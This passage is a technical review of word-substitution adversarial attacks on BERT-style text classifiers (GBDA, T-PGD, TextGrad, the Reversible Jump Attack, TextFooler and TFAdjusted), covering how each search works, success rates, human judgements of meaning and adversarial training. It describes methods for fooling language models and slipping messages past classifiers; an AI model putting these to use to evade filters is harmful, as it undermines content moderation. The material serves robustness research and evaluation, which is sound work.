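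GBDA can substitute any token in the vocabulary and has no firm limit on how many tokens it changes. In one MNLI pair, the premise is that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits where these exist, and the hypothesis is "There is no assigned value". GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", and the victim model's prediction changed from contradiction to entailment. A careful reader might well agree with the new prediction, in which case the model made no error.

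### T-PGD: pushing the word vectors

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard method for attacking image models. The attacker repeatedly moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the model's loss, and shrinks the total change whenever it exceeds a limit. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied PGD to word vectors in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* and called the result T-PGD. *CV* and *NLP* stand for computer vision and natural language processing.

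T-PGD needs a surrogate, a BERT that the attacker has fine-tuned for the same task. It adds a small change δ to the vectors of all the tokens and updates it by

δ ← Proj(δ + α g/‖g‖),

where g is the gradient of the surrogate's loss, α is the step size, and Proj keeps δ within the limit. The surrogate then processes the changed vectors as far as one of its later layers. From there, the output layer that BERT used in pre-training to fill in masked words predicts a token for each position. Most positions give back their original word, but where the change is large enough, a different word comes out.

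If the new text does not fool the victim, T-PGD continues from the shifted vectors rather than from the vectors of the words it has just produced. Several small shifts can therefore together produce a new word even if none would be enough alone. The attack queries the victim only with texts that it has not tried before and that are more similar to the original than its earlier attempts. A successful text must also pass a similarity threshold and contain no antonyms of the original words.

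Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified texts from each dataset. T-PGD had access only to the victim's labels, while the two-stage attacks had access to its probabilities. The table compares T-PGD's success rate with the highest rate among PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack in each case.

| Victim | SST-2: best two-stage attack | T-PGD | AG's News: best two-stage attack | T-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
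| BERT | 90.4% | 97.0% | 88.7% | 94.5% |
| RoBERTa | 93.5% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 99.3% |
| ALBERT | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.3% | 99.2% |
| XLNet | 97.3% | 97.3% | 91.5% | 94.1% |

The surrogate was always BERT, so in the last three rows the gradients came from a different kind of model than the one attacked. T-PGD still did better on AG's News against all three models. On SST-2 its lead over BERT-Attack was at most 1.2 points, which could be chance. Training the surrogate on other reviews did little harm. Against BERT on SST-2, the success rate was 93.3% with a surrogate trained on IMDB and 96.4% with one trained on Amazon reviews.

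These results depend heavily on access to the victim model's outputs. When Yuan and colleagues tested RoBERTa on texts that T-PGD had generated against BERT, only 45.3% fooled it, compared with 94.8% when T-PGD could query RoBERTa repeatedly. The transfer rate was 11.0% for BERT-Attack and 18.0% for TextFooler, but the particle swarm attack, which uses no gradients, nearly matched T-PGD at 44.7%.

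Against XLNet on SST-2, T-PGD and BERT-Attack both succeeded on 97.3% of the sentences, so their averages cover nearly the same texts and make a useful comparison. On average, T-PGD changed 14.8% of the words and BERT-Attack 23.8%, but T-PGD needed 211 queries instead of 67. When Yuan and colleagues asked people to label texts from SST-2, their labels matched the official ones on 92% of the originals, 68% of T-PGD's texts and 48% of BERT-Attack's.

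*Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) also reports higher success and fewer queries for a PGD attack than for BERT-Attack.

### Turning numbers back into words

A gradient attack can find a blend of vectors that fools the victim model even when no actual text near that blend does. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that texts sampled from GBDA's table can fail even after the loss has fallen as intended, so they keep sampling.

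GBDA can fail because it draws each position independently. Suppose a review's label changes only if "funny" and "charming" are both replaced, and the table gives each replacement a probability of 90%. Both replacements then occur in 81% of draws. If the victim model instead misclassifies the review when exactly one of the two words is replaced, the table cannot encode "one or the other". With a probability of 50% for each replacement, half of the draws replace both words or neither. Extra draws solve this if successful combinations are not too rare, but each draw requires a query.

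T-PGD's decoder can introduce unwanted word changes by itself. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient with random noise of a similar size, the attack still succeeded on 47.5% of SST-2 sentences against BERT, though average similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.79. To limit these changes, T-PGD penalises shifts that would stop the decoder from recovering the original sentence. Without this penalty, success against BERT rose from 97.0% to 100%, but similarity again fell to 0.79 and the increase in perplexity more than doubled. Like the penalty, decoding from a later layer preserves more of the text but fools the victim model less often.

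*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) avoids some of the loss by returning to real words at every step. The attack assigns a probability to changing each position and to choosing each candidate word there. At every step, it draws 20 texts from these probabilities, averages their gradients and updates both sets of probabilities together. It then adjusts them to keep the expected number of changes within a cap. After 20 steps, it draws 20 final texts and keeps the most fluent one that fools the victim. Removing the random sampling lowered the success rate by between 6 and 14 percentage points, which is the most direct measurement of what an attack can lose by calculating gradients away from real texts.

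A smaller problem is that the victim's tokenizer may split a word differently from GBDA. For example, GBDA may choose the pieces "jui" and "cy" to form "juicy", but the tokenizer splits that word into "juic" and "y", so the victim receives different input from the one the attack tested. Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens and rarely made the attack fail. They calculated all their accuracies after converting the texts back into tokens.

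### The Reversible Jump Attack

A sampling attack moves only between real texts, so it needs no such conversion. In *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) sample the number of changed words, their positions and their substitutes together. They do this with a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each text depends only on the one before it.

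The attack first deletes each word in turn to measure its importance, as TextFooler does, but uses the results only as a guide. Each step then proposes either changing one more word or restoring one. Restoring becomes more likely when the changed words include most of the important ones. To change a word, the attack picks an unchanged word at random and draws a substitute that appears both in HowNet and among the predictions of a masked language model. To restore one, it picks a changed word at random.

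The attack scores a text b, given the original x, by

π(b) = (1 − F(b)) × Sem(x, b),

where F(b) is the victim's probability for the correct label and Sem is the similarity score. It moves from the current text a to the proposed text b with probability

min{1, π(b) q(a | b) / [π(a) q(b | a)]}.

Here q(b | a) is the probability of proposing b from a, and q(a | b) is the probability of proposing a from b. These terms correct for proposing some moves more often than others. When they are equal, the rule always accepts a higher-scoring text and sometimes accepts a lower-scoring one. Suppose the current text has a 0.80 probability of the correct label and a similarity of 0.95, for a score of 0.19. A proposal with 0.60 and 0.90 scores 0.36, so the attack accepts it. It would accept the reverse move 53% of the time, which allows it to leave a bad combination of substitutions.

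The published formula for q is hard to reconcile with this description. It takes exponentials of summed importance scores, and in the paper's example those scores add up to about 50. With sums that large, the sampler would almost always propose a first change and almost never propose undoing it, so the acceptance rule would reject nearly every first change. The working version presumably rescales the scores.

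A further step, modification reduction, removes unnecessary changes. Each substituted word has a chance of reverting to the original, ranging from 50% for an importance score of 0 down to 12% for a score of 2. The step accepts or rejects the result by a similar rule, then redraws the remaining substitutes without changing their number. The main attack continues from this text. Ni and colleagues report the following results against BERT and smaller models derived from BERT and RoBERTa. Emotion is a dataset of short messages that the victim model sorts into six feelings.

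| Dataset | TextFooler: success | Words changed | PWWS: success | Words changed | Jump attack alone: success | Words changed | With reduction: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 89.3% | 21.6% | 76.8% | 17.9% | 95.1% | 11.1% | 96.7% | 10.3% |
| Emotion | 90.1% | 10.2% | 91.8% | 10.2% | 97.1% | 8.5% | 97.3% | 7.1% |
| SST-2 | 90.4% | 15.3% | 93.9% | 17.2% | 96.4% | 15.3% | 98.7% | 11.2% |
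| IMDB | 96.3% | 5.6% | 99.0% | 7.8% | 92.1% | 5.9% | 100.0% | 4.3% |

The full attack succeeded more often than either two-stage attack on every dataset and changed fewer words, so succeeding only on easier texts cannot explain its lower modification rates. On IMDB, though, the jump attack alone did worse than TextFooler on both measures. The reduction step reversed this by removing changes and also raising the success rate, probably because it tries new substitutes. On AG's News, Ni and colleagues added this step to TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and two other attacks, and all five then changed fewer words. A two-stage attack may therefore get much of the benefit of joint search by adding a reduction step.

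One of the paper's examples shows that a ranking can miss an effective substitution. In "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers", deleting "because" hardly affects the victim model's output, so a ranking attack would try that word late. The jump attack replaced it with "as" and changed the predicted label. PWWS replaced three other words, including "not" with "really", and failed.

TextFooler and BERT-Attack skip stop words, so they would not have considered changing "because" if it was on their lists. Pronouns, prepositions and similar words made up 31% of the jump attack's changes on AG's News, compared with 10% for each of the other two. Some of the jump attack's advantage may therefore come from changing words that the other two exclude.

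### What each attack needs

| Attack | Access to the victim | Also needs | Limit on changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | Gradients, or labels alone with a surrogate | A language model with the same tokens as the model that supplies the gradients | Penalties only |
| TextGrad | Gradients | A masked language model for candidates | A cap, 25% of the word count in the main tests |
| T-PGD | Labels | A surrogate for the same task | Minimum similarity |
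| Reversible Jump Attack | Probabilities | A masked language model and HowNet | Similarity as part of the score |

Ni and colleagues do not report query counts, but they allowed 1,000 rounds per text. Each round scores up to three new texts, so an attack could use about 3,000 queries, although results levelled off after about 100 rounds. On the short Emotion messages, their attack took 56 seconds per text, compared with 41 for TextFooler and less than one for PWWS.

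GBDA, T-PGD and the Reversible Jump Attack were all compared with two-stage attacks that used different candidate words and constraints. Ni and colleagues also tested the Reversible Jump Attack with several sources of candidates, against an older kind of network on AG's News. It succeeded on 85.1% of texts with HowNet alone, 83.1% with BERT's suggestions alone, and 93.8% with words from both HowNet and the larger RoBERTa. PWWS, which uses WordNet, succeeded on 85.3% against the same network, so the choice of candidates is enough to account for the Reversible Jump Attack's whole lead over PWWS in this test.

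Success went up when a word had to appear in both sources, even though this requirement shrinks the search space. Removing options cannot raise the success rate of an exhaustive search, but it can help a sampler that draws substitutes at random, because fewer attempts are wasted when the remaining candidates are better.

Hou and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They took an attack that ranks the words first and then replaces them greedily, and gave it TextGrad's candidates and the same 25% cap. They attacked BERT. RTE and QNLI are two more datasets of sentence pairs.

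| Dataset | Ranking first: success | Perplexity | TextGrad: success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.8% | 428 | 93.5% | 266 |
| MNLI | 88.2% | 263 | 94.1% | 193 |
| RTE | 60.7% | 501 | 71.9% | 203 |
| QNLI | 68.0% | 444 | 70.5% | 298 |
| AG's News | 60.4% | 524 | 74.5% | 303 |

With the candidates held fixed, joint optimisation gained between 2.5 and 14 points and produced more fluent text. But TextGrad also used the victim's gradients, could restart up to ten times, and selected the most fluent of its successful texts, so the gain does not come from joint choice alone. Hou and colleagues did not run a full greedy search over the same candidates, which would have helped separate these effects.

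In their tests with a tighter cap of 5% of the words, which is about one change in a typical SST-2 sentence, TextGrad succeeded on 31.6% of sentences and the ranking attack on 18.0%. With only one change, there are no later positions to re-rank, so the gap probably comes from TextGrad choosing the word and its substitute as a pair, helped by the gradients.

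## TextFooler with stricter limits on meaning and grammar

An attack can have a high success rate because its search is good or because its tests of the altered texts are lenient. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, Morris and colleagues studied these two causes separately for TextFooler. They asked people to judge its altered texts, then kept the search the same and tightened the tests until people mostly accepted the results. The success rate against BERT fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. In another experiment, they changed the search and kept the tests the same.

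### What readers thought of the altered texts

The team attacked BERT with TextFooler, and an LSTM with an older attack that uses a genetic algorithm. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 altered texts that had fooled the model and paid ten people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge each one. The judges saw the original and altered texts side by side, in random order, with the differences highlighted. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning."

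TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both well below the 4 that Morris and colleagues require. The gap between the attacks is weak evidence about their search methods, because the victim models and filters differed too. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler did better because it checks sentence similarity. On average, only about five of the ten judges gave the most common answer.

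Another group of judges read a shuffled mix of original and altered film reviews from MR and answered the question "Is this text real or computer-altered?" They were right 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They caught 57% of the altered texts and wrongly flagged 19% of the originals. Half of TextFooler's texts had more grammar errors than their originals, according to a grammar checker.

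### Turning the ratings into limits

The stricter version, TFAdjusted, has three new limits and applies all of them at every step of the search.

The first is on word vectors. Judges looked at pairs of words and said whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Morris and colleagues grouped the answers by the cosine similarity of the counter-fitted vectors and chose a minimum of 0.90. They give TextFooler's minimum as 0.5, although Jin and colleagues' paper has 0.7. For vectors u and v of length 1, the distance between them follows from the angle θ:

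‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

A minimum cosine of 0.5 therefore allows a distance of up to 1, and a minimum of 0.90 allows only 0.45.

With the word limit in place, the team generated altered texts at five minimum sentence similarities, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per level. At 0.98, judges on average agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. A looser word limit might have required a different sentence limit.

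According to the paper, the sentence scores came from a version of BERT trained to judge similarity. But Morris and colleagues named a different encoder, the Universal Sentence Encoder, in the notes they published with their code. The discrepancy matters to anyone who reuses the threshold, because scores from different encoders are not comparable.

Finally, TFAdjusted rejects any replacement that introduces an error the grammar checker can detect.

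### Success before and after

| Dataset | TextFooler: success | TFAdjusted: success | TextFooler: meaning rating | TFAdjusted: meaning rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

Judges were also worse at telling the new altered MR reviews from real ones, with accuracy falling from 69.2% to 58.8%. The ratings are averages, though, so some texts that passed the new limits probably still scored below 4, and on Yelp even the average was below 4.

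Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) reproduced the drop in success in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. Against BERT, TextFooler had success rates of 99% on IMDB, 81% on AG's News and 96% on SST-2, while TFAdjusted had 11%, 5% and 5%.

To see which limit did the most, Morris and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Limits in force | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
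|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Without the word limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Without the sentence limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |

(The paper gives both 14.3% and 14.8% for the full attack on MNLI.)

The limit on word similarity clearly reduces attack success the most. Without it, success on IMDB was slightly higher than TextFooler's original 85.0%, so requiring a sentence similarity of 0.98 hardly limits attacks on long reviews. On MR, where the texts average about 20 words, the sentence limit still held success to 52.9%.

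The grammar check lowered attack success by less than two points on every dataset. But it had little left to reject, probably because most of the ungrammatical candidates had already failed one of the other limits.

### Changing the search under the same limits

Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the genetic attack, which seemed to favour ranking the words first. Morris and colleagues tested this on 1,000 MR reviews by running both searches under each set of limits:

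| Limits | Search | Success | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (TFAdjusted) | Ranking | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Strict (TFAdjusted) | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |
| Loose (TextFooler) | Ranking | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| Loose (TextFooler) | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |

The genetic algorithm did better both times, so TextFooler's published lead came from its looser limits. (The 91.1% for ranking is higher than the 86.6% elsewhere in the paper, which does not explain the difference.)

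Replacing the ranking with a joint search by genetic algorithm added 1.4 points to the success rate under the strict limits and 3.9 under the loose ones. Loosening the limits added 80.5 points with the ranking and 83.0 with the genetic algorithm. This suggests that a large difference in success rate between two attacks is more likely to come from their limits than from their search methods.

The 3.9-point gain is too large to be chance. The 1.4-point gain amounts to only 14 reviews. It would also be too large to be chance if the two searches had different outcomes on about 50 reviews or fewer, which is likely because the strict limits leave both searches nearly the same few options. The meaning ratings hardly differed, at 4.06 for ranking and 4.11 for the genetic algorithm.

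The query counts show how few permitted substitutes there are. Ranking the words of a 20-word review takes about 20 queries, so the ranking attack used only about seven to test substitutes. A review with seven permitted substitutes, two each for three words and one for a fourth, has at most 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 − 1 = 53 altered versions, and an attacker could try them all. The genetic algorithm used 4,432 queries, probably because it kept recombining the same few changes until it ran out of rounds.

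A genetic algorithm is also a poor representative of joint search, as the larger benchmark showed. And both sets of limits here are near an extreme, where most attacks fail or most succeed. Berger and colleagues also tested an intermediate setting, with minimum word and text similarities of 0.7. These are their success rates against BERT on MR:

| Minimum similarity | Ranking by deletion | Greedy search | Beam search, b = 8 |
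|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 17.0% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| 0.7 | 78.8% | 84.6% | 90.2% |
| No limits | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

Beam search had a success rate 4.8 points higher than ranking under the strictest limits, 11.4 points higher under the intermediate limits and 0.2 points higher with no limits. The choice of search therefore matters most when the limits leave an attack some alternatives but not too many. Loosening the limits had a larger effect. Going from 0.9 to 0.7 raised the success rate of plain ranking by 62 points, over five times the largest gain from a better search.

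### Whether the limits are too strict

Morris and colleagues set their thresholds where the average judge agreed that the meaning was preserved, which excludes every acceptable replacement with a lower score. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection, and its judges accepted some replacements below both thresholds.

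The appendix of Morris and colleagues' paper shows ten attempted attacks on randomly chosen MR reviews. TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. Some of the examples lost under the stricter limits were poor, such as the one in which "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals". But TextFooler also changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which moved BERT's prediction from 99.1% negative to 86.6% positive. Many readers would accept that change, and TFAdjusted found no successful attack to replace it.

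*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* gives an idea of how many acceptable texts the strict limits discard. The victim models were versions of RoBERTa, and five annotators judged up to 100 successful texts from each attack. The "real" rate counts only texts that the annotators accepted. TFAdjusted did best with the paper's own sentence encoder, so the table uses that version. TextFooler uses its usual encoder.

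| Dataset | TextFooler: success | TextFooler: real | TFAdjusted: success | TFAdjusted: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 11.7% | 9.1% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 10.8% | 9.8% |
| Film reviews | 96.4% | 41.5% | 12.6% | 11.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Annotators accepted a much larger share of TFAdjusted's texts, but TextFooler still produced more acceptable texts in total on every dataset, and over three times as many on film reviews. However, the annotators judged whether the two texts had a "similar meaning", a wording that Morris and colleagues consider too generous. With Morris and colleagues' own question, they would probably have accepted fewer of TextFooler's texts.

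No similarity threshold can correct a score that ranks texts in the wrong order. The Universal Sentence Encoder gives "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 to "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 to "This movie is so tasty", so any minimum that accepts "tasty" also accepts "bad". The paper's alternative encoder, which averages the text vectors of seven small classifiers, each trained on labelled data, gives 0.63 for "bad" and 0.95 for "tasty".

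When TextFooler used this encoder and kept its other limits, it succeeded on 89.0% of the film reviews and had a real rate of 61.4%. A better measure of meaning thus helped more than a stricter threshold. Some of the seven classifiers were trained on film and Yelp reviews labelled by sentiment, which may have helped on these tests, but the real rate also rose on both sets of tweets.

Stricter limits can yield more valid texts. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a gradient attack to reword questions to small versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Each reworded question must then pass a separate test that it and the original imply each other. The strictest similarity threshold, 0.990, gave fewer successes before that test but the most after it, at 16.7% for Llama and 20.0% for Gemma.

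This is likely because a loose threshold lets an attack accept a bad text when it could have found a good one. The same can happen with TextFooler, because it stops as soon as the label changes. Whether a stricter limit helps depends on how often the search then finds a better text rather than none, and with a word limit of 0.90 it usually finds none.

Small changes to the limits can have large effects. Yoo and Qi set A2T's minimum similarity at 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, and let it change at most 10% of the words. It succeeded against BERT on 42.9% of IMDB reviews, 25.4% of Yelp reviews, 20.9% of MR reviews and 53.3% of SNLI pairs. These rates are two to seven times those of TFAdjusted. A2T also ranks words differently and uses a different sentence encoder, so the looser limits may not explain all of the difference. Yoo and Qi did not ask people to rate the altered texts, so it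 is unclear how many of the extra successes are valid.

### What the remaining successes show

Morris and colleagues conclude that models are "relatively robust" to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. But some of the 5% to 15% of attacks that still succeed expose clear errors. BERT classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when TFAdjusted changed "film" to "films", even though the review is still negative.

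Other successes are less striking because BERT's confidence was already low. In a review that credits a film with "some clever bits" but calls it only partly satisfying, TFAdjusted changed "bits" to "traits", and BERT's prediction went from 60.8% negative to 56.9% positive. Any model has some texts near its decision boundary, where almost any change may alter the label. Morris and colleagues do not report BERT's confidence before each successful attack, so the share of successes that started near the boundary is unknown.

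Finding these texts does not take a sophisticated search, since even Berger and colleagues' random baseline fooled BERT on 11.5% of MR reviews under similar limits. TextFooler's remaining success is therefore better evidence that BERT is sensitive to small changes than that TextFooler searches well.

TFAdjusted's result is not an upper bound either, because it uses one source of substitutes and one simple search, and people can find changes that it does not allow. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 people to fool a RoBERTa model by replacing single words in IMDB reviews. The participants saw how much each word mattered to the model and got its new prediction after every change. They fooled it on 86% of reviews in a practice round without rules about meaning or grammar, and on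 48.8% when they had to preserve both.

Independent judges found that only 58% of those successes, or about 28% of all the reviews, kept the original sentiment. That is still twice TFAdjusted's rate on IMDB. The participants needed only 10.9 queries on average.

The same judges rated TextFooler's altered reviews, and 93% of the successful ones kept the original sentiment. TextFooler fooled this model on 99.4% of the reviews, so it had a valid attack on about 92% of them if the altered text only has to keep the sentiment, a much looser standard than keeping the meaning. For film reviews like these, estimates of vulnerability can therefore range from about 14% to above 90%, depending mostly on what the altered text has to preserve.

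A low success rate can be enough for some attackers. If a sender has 20 different messages and each has an independent 5.3% chance of getting past a filter, at least one gets through 66% of the time. A company that wants to know how often its classifier will misclassify ordinary rewordings needs a different figure, because an attack searches for the worst wording.

### Training on the altered texts

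Adversarial training adds altered texts to a model's training data, with the original texts' labels, to try to make the model more robust. It should work less well if many of the altered texts have changed meaning, because their labels are then wrong. Morris and colleagues attacked the 9,595 training texts of MR. TextFooler produced 7,382 successful altered texts, and TFAdjusted produced 825. They added each set to a separate copy of the original data and trained BERT five times on each copy, with different random starting points.

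Training BERT on TextFooler's examples lowered its accuracy on ordinary test reviews, though not by much, while training it on TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Morris and colleagues attacked the new models and found no significant improvement in resistance to either attack. Jin and colleagues had reported that such training helped. Morris and colleagues suggest that this may have been luck, because robustness varied considerably between their own training runs and Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each dataset.

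The result does not rule out adversarial training in general. The 825 examples added less than 9% to the training data, and all came from attacks made before the new training began. Yoo and Qi instead generated fresh examples before each of three rounds of training, so the attacks targeted the model as it changed. They started with A2T's limits, which are looser than TFAdjusted's but stricter than TextFooler's.

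| Dataset | A2T: before training | After | TextFooler: before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9% | 12.7% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| MR | 20.9% | 13.2% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| Yelp | 25.4% | 11.5% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| SNLI | 53.3% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 92.2% |

The training cut A2T's success by 37% to 71% and changed BERT's accuracy on unaltered texts by no more than about half a point. The improvement was smallest on MR, the only dataset that Morris and colleagues used for training, which may partly explain why they found no improvement.

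TextFooler remained almost as successful as before, except on IMDB. A model can learn to ignore changes between close synonyms and still respond to the larger changes that TextFooler makes. Training the model to ignore those larger changes would be a mistake when they alter the text's meaning.

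## Whether the replacements are synonyms and whether readers notice

Many of the words that word-substitution attacks insert are not synonyms of the words they replace, although researchers often call these methods "synonym attacks". *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tests language models that review scientific papers, gives two altered versions of one sentence. TextFooler's version begins "The paragon can also be used", apparently in place of "The model". "Paragon" is a synonym of "model" in the wrong sense, and most readers would stumble over it. BERT-Attack's version keeps "model" but has "explicit relation discovery" where TextFooler's has "implicit", which reads smoothly but reverses the meaning.

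### Judging one replacement at a time

Hauser and colleagues asked crowdworkers about single replacements rather than whole texts. They attacked BERT on AG's News and short Yelp reviews with TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, which, like BERT-Attack, takes its candidate replacements from BERT. BAE requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, while the version of BERT-Attack they used requires only 0.2.

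For each attack, workers judged 100 pairs of words without context and another 100 in an 11-word window of text. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". Each score averages ten ratings for pairs without context and five for pairs in context.

| Attack | Success, AG's News | Success, Yelp | Scored above 5, words alone | Scored above 5, in context |
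|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% | 22% | 24% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 92.2% | 21% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% | 4% | 7% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 31.5% | 0% | 3% |

Workers accepted only 24% of replacements in context even for TextFooler, the best of the four attacks. PWWS scored almost as well as TextFooler when workers saw only the words, but its average score fell from 3.83 to 2.70 in context. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, whose synonyms are often related to the original word but wrong for the sentence. BAE did worst despite its high similarity threshold, because BERT predicts words that fit the sentence whether or not they mean the same thing as the original.

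The judges needed careful instructions too. In a first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. Hauser and colleagues then added a warning and test pairs, and rejected workers who gave strange answers to the test pairs.

### From single replacements to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues count an altered text as valid only if every replacement in it is valid. If each replacement has a probability v of being valid, and the replacements are independent, a text with k changes is valid with probability v^k. Averaging over all the successful attacks gives

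P(valid) = Σₖ p(k) v^k,

where p(k) is the share of successful attacks that change k words. With a pass mark of 5, they estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid, slightly fewer for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. That is the basis for their claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

The formula also implies that texts with fewer changed words are more likely to be valid. At v = 0.9, a text with three changes has a 73% chance of being valid, and a text with six has a 53% chance. At TextFooler's v of 0.24, the chance is below 6% with two changes and 1.4% with three. Most of TextFooler's estimated 4% must therefore come from texts with one or two changes. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on the training data, such texts made up 26% of its successes on Yelp and 11% on AG's News.

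Joint attacks could produce more valid texts because they change fewer words. In the benchmark of search methods, beam search changed about 5 words in a 150-word review and a fixed ranking about 10. If each substitution is valid with probability v = 0.9, about 59% of texts would be valid with 5 changes and 35% with 10. But a joint search looks through the whole text for the most damaging substitutes, and these may be further from the original words in meaning. If this lowered v below 0.81, beam search would produce fewer valid texts than the fixed ranking. The four attacks that Hauser and colleagues compared use different candidates, so their results do not show how v depends on the search.

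### Testing the independence assumption

Hauser and colleagues admit that replacements are not independent, but argue that their estimate is probably too high. A reader who has already seen one odd word may be less forgiving of the next. They also point out that most of these attacks choose the last replacement for its similarity to the original, so it tends to be better than the others. Suppose a text has two replacements, and the last has a 40% chance of being valid while the first has an 8% chance. The average is still 24%, but the chance that both are valid is only 3.2%, compared with 5.8% under the formula.

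But in a text with a single change, that change is also the last, so its chance would be 40% and the formula's 24% would be too low. These texts contribute much of the total. Good replacements may also be concentrated in certain texts, because some texts contain many words with close synonyms. If v were 0.48 in half the texts and 0 in the other half, 11.5% of the texts with two changes would be valid, twice the formula's figure.

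It's therefore unclear whether the estimate is too high or too low. But if every text had the same number of changes, the share of wholly valid texts could not exceed the share of valid replacements, which is 24% for TextFooler, however clustered those replacements were. The conclusion that most successes are invalid by this standard is much safer than the exact range of 96% to 99%.

The nominal and "real" success rates in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* imply that its annotators, who judged whole texts, accepted 43% of TextFooler's successful texts on film reviews, 8% on Yelp, and 27% and 39% on the two sets of tweets.

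All of these shares are higher than 4%, partly because the standard was looser. Annotators rated only similarity of meaning, with instructions to ignore typos and grammatical slips, and a text passed if its average score reached the midpoint of the scale. The film reviews had between two and three changes each, so an acceptance rate of 43% corresponds to a v of about 0.72.

If that v also held on Yelp, where TextFooler changed roughly 16 words in a 150-word review, only 0.5% of the texts would pass, but the annotators accepted 8 out of 100. Acceptance was lower with more changes, but it fell far less than it would under independence. Clustering may explain this, or annotators may simply overlook some changes in a long review.

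### Checking the senses in a dictionary

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) used WordNet instead of human judges. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and its synonym in that sense is "commend". "Urge" and "advocate" belong to another sense, as in "The travel agent recommends not to travel". PWWS puts the synonyms for all senses into one candidate set.

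Chiang and Lee used software to identify the sense of each original word in 4,140 news texts that PWWS had altered to fool BERT. Of the 26,600 replacements, only 20.2% were synonyms of the original word in the right sense. Another 75.4% were synonyms of the word in a different sense, and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb.

They also examined the candidates that other attacks choose from. For each word that TextFooler had changed in a set of news texts, they collected the top 30 candidates from three sources and sorted them by type. These are the average numbers per word:

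| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, other sense | Other form of the word | Antonym | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

An average of 0.22 means that at least 78% of the words had no right-sense synonym among their 30 candidates. A search method can only choose from the candidate set, so for most of these words the order of replacement does not affect whether the attack uses a true synonym.

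A dictionary test rejects some replacements that work well in context. "I highly endorse it" would fail because "endorse" is not in WordNet's entry for "recommend". The software can also pick the wrong sense of the original word. Chiang and Lee defend the test by arguing that being a WordNet synonym is a minimum requirement, since a word that is not a synonym is less likely to be a valid replacement. But they did not ask people to judge the candidates in the last column, which make up more than 90% of the total.

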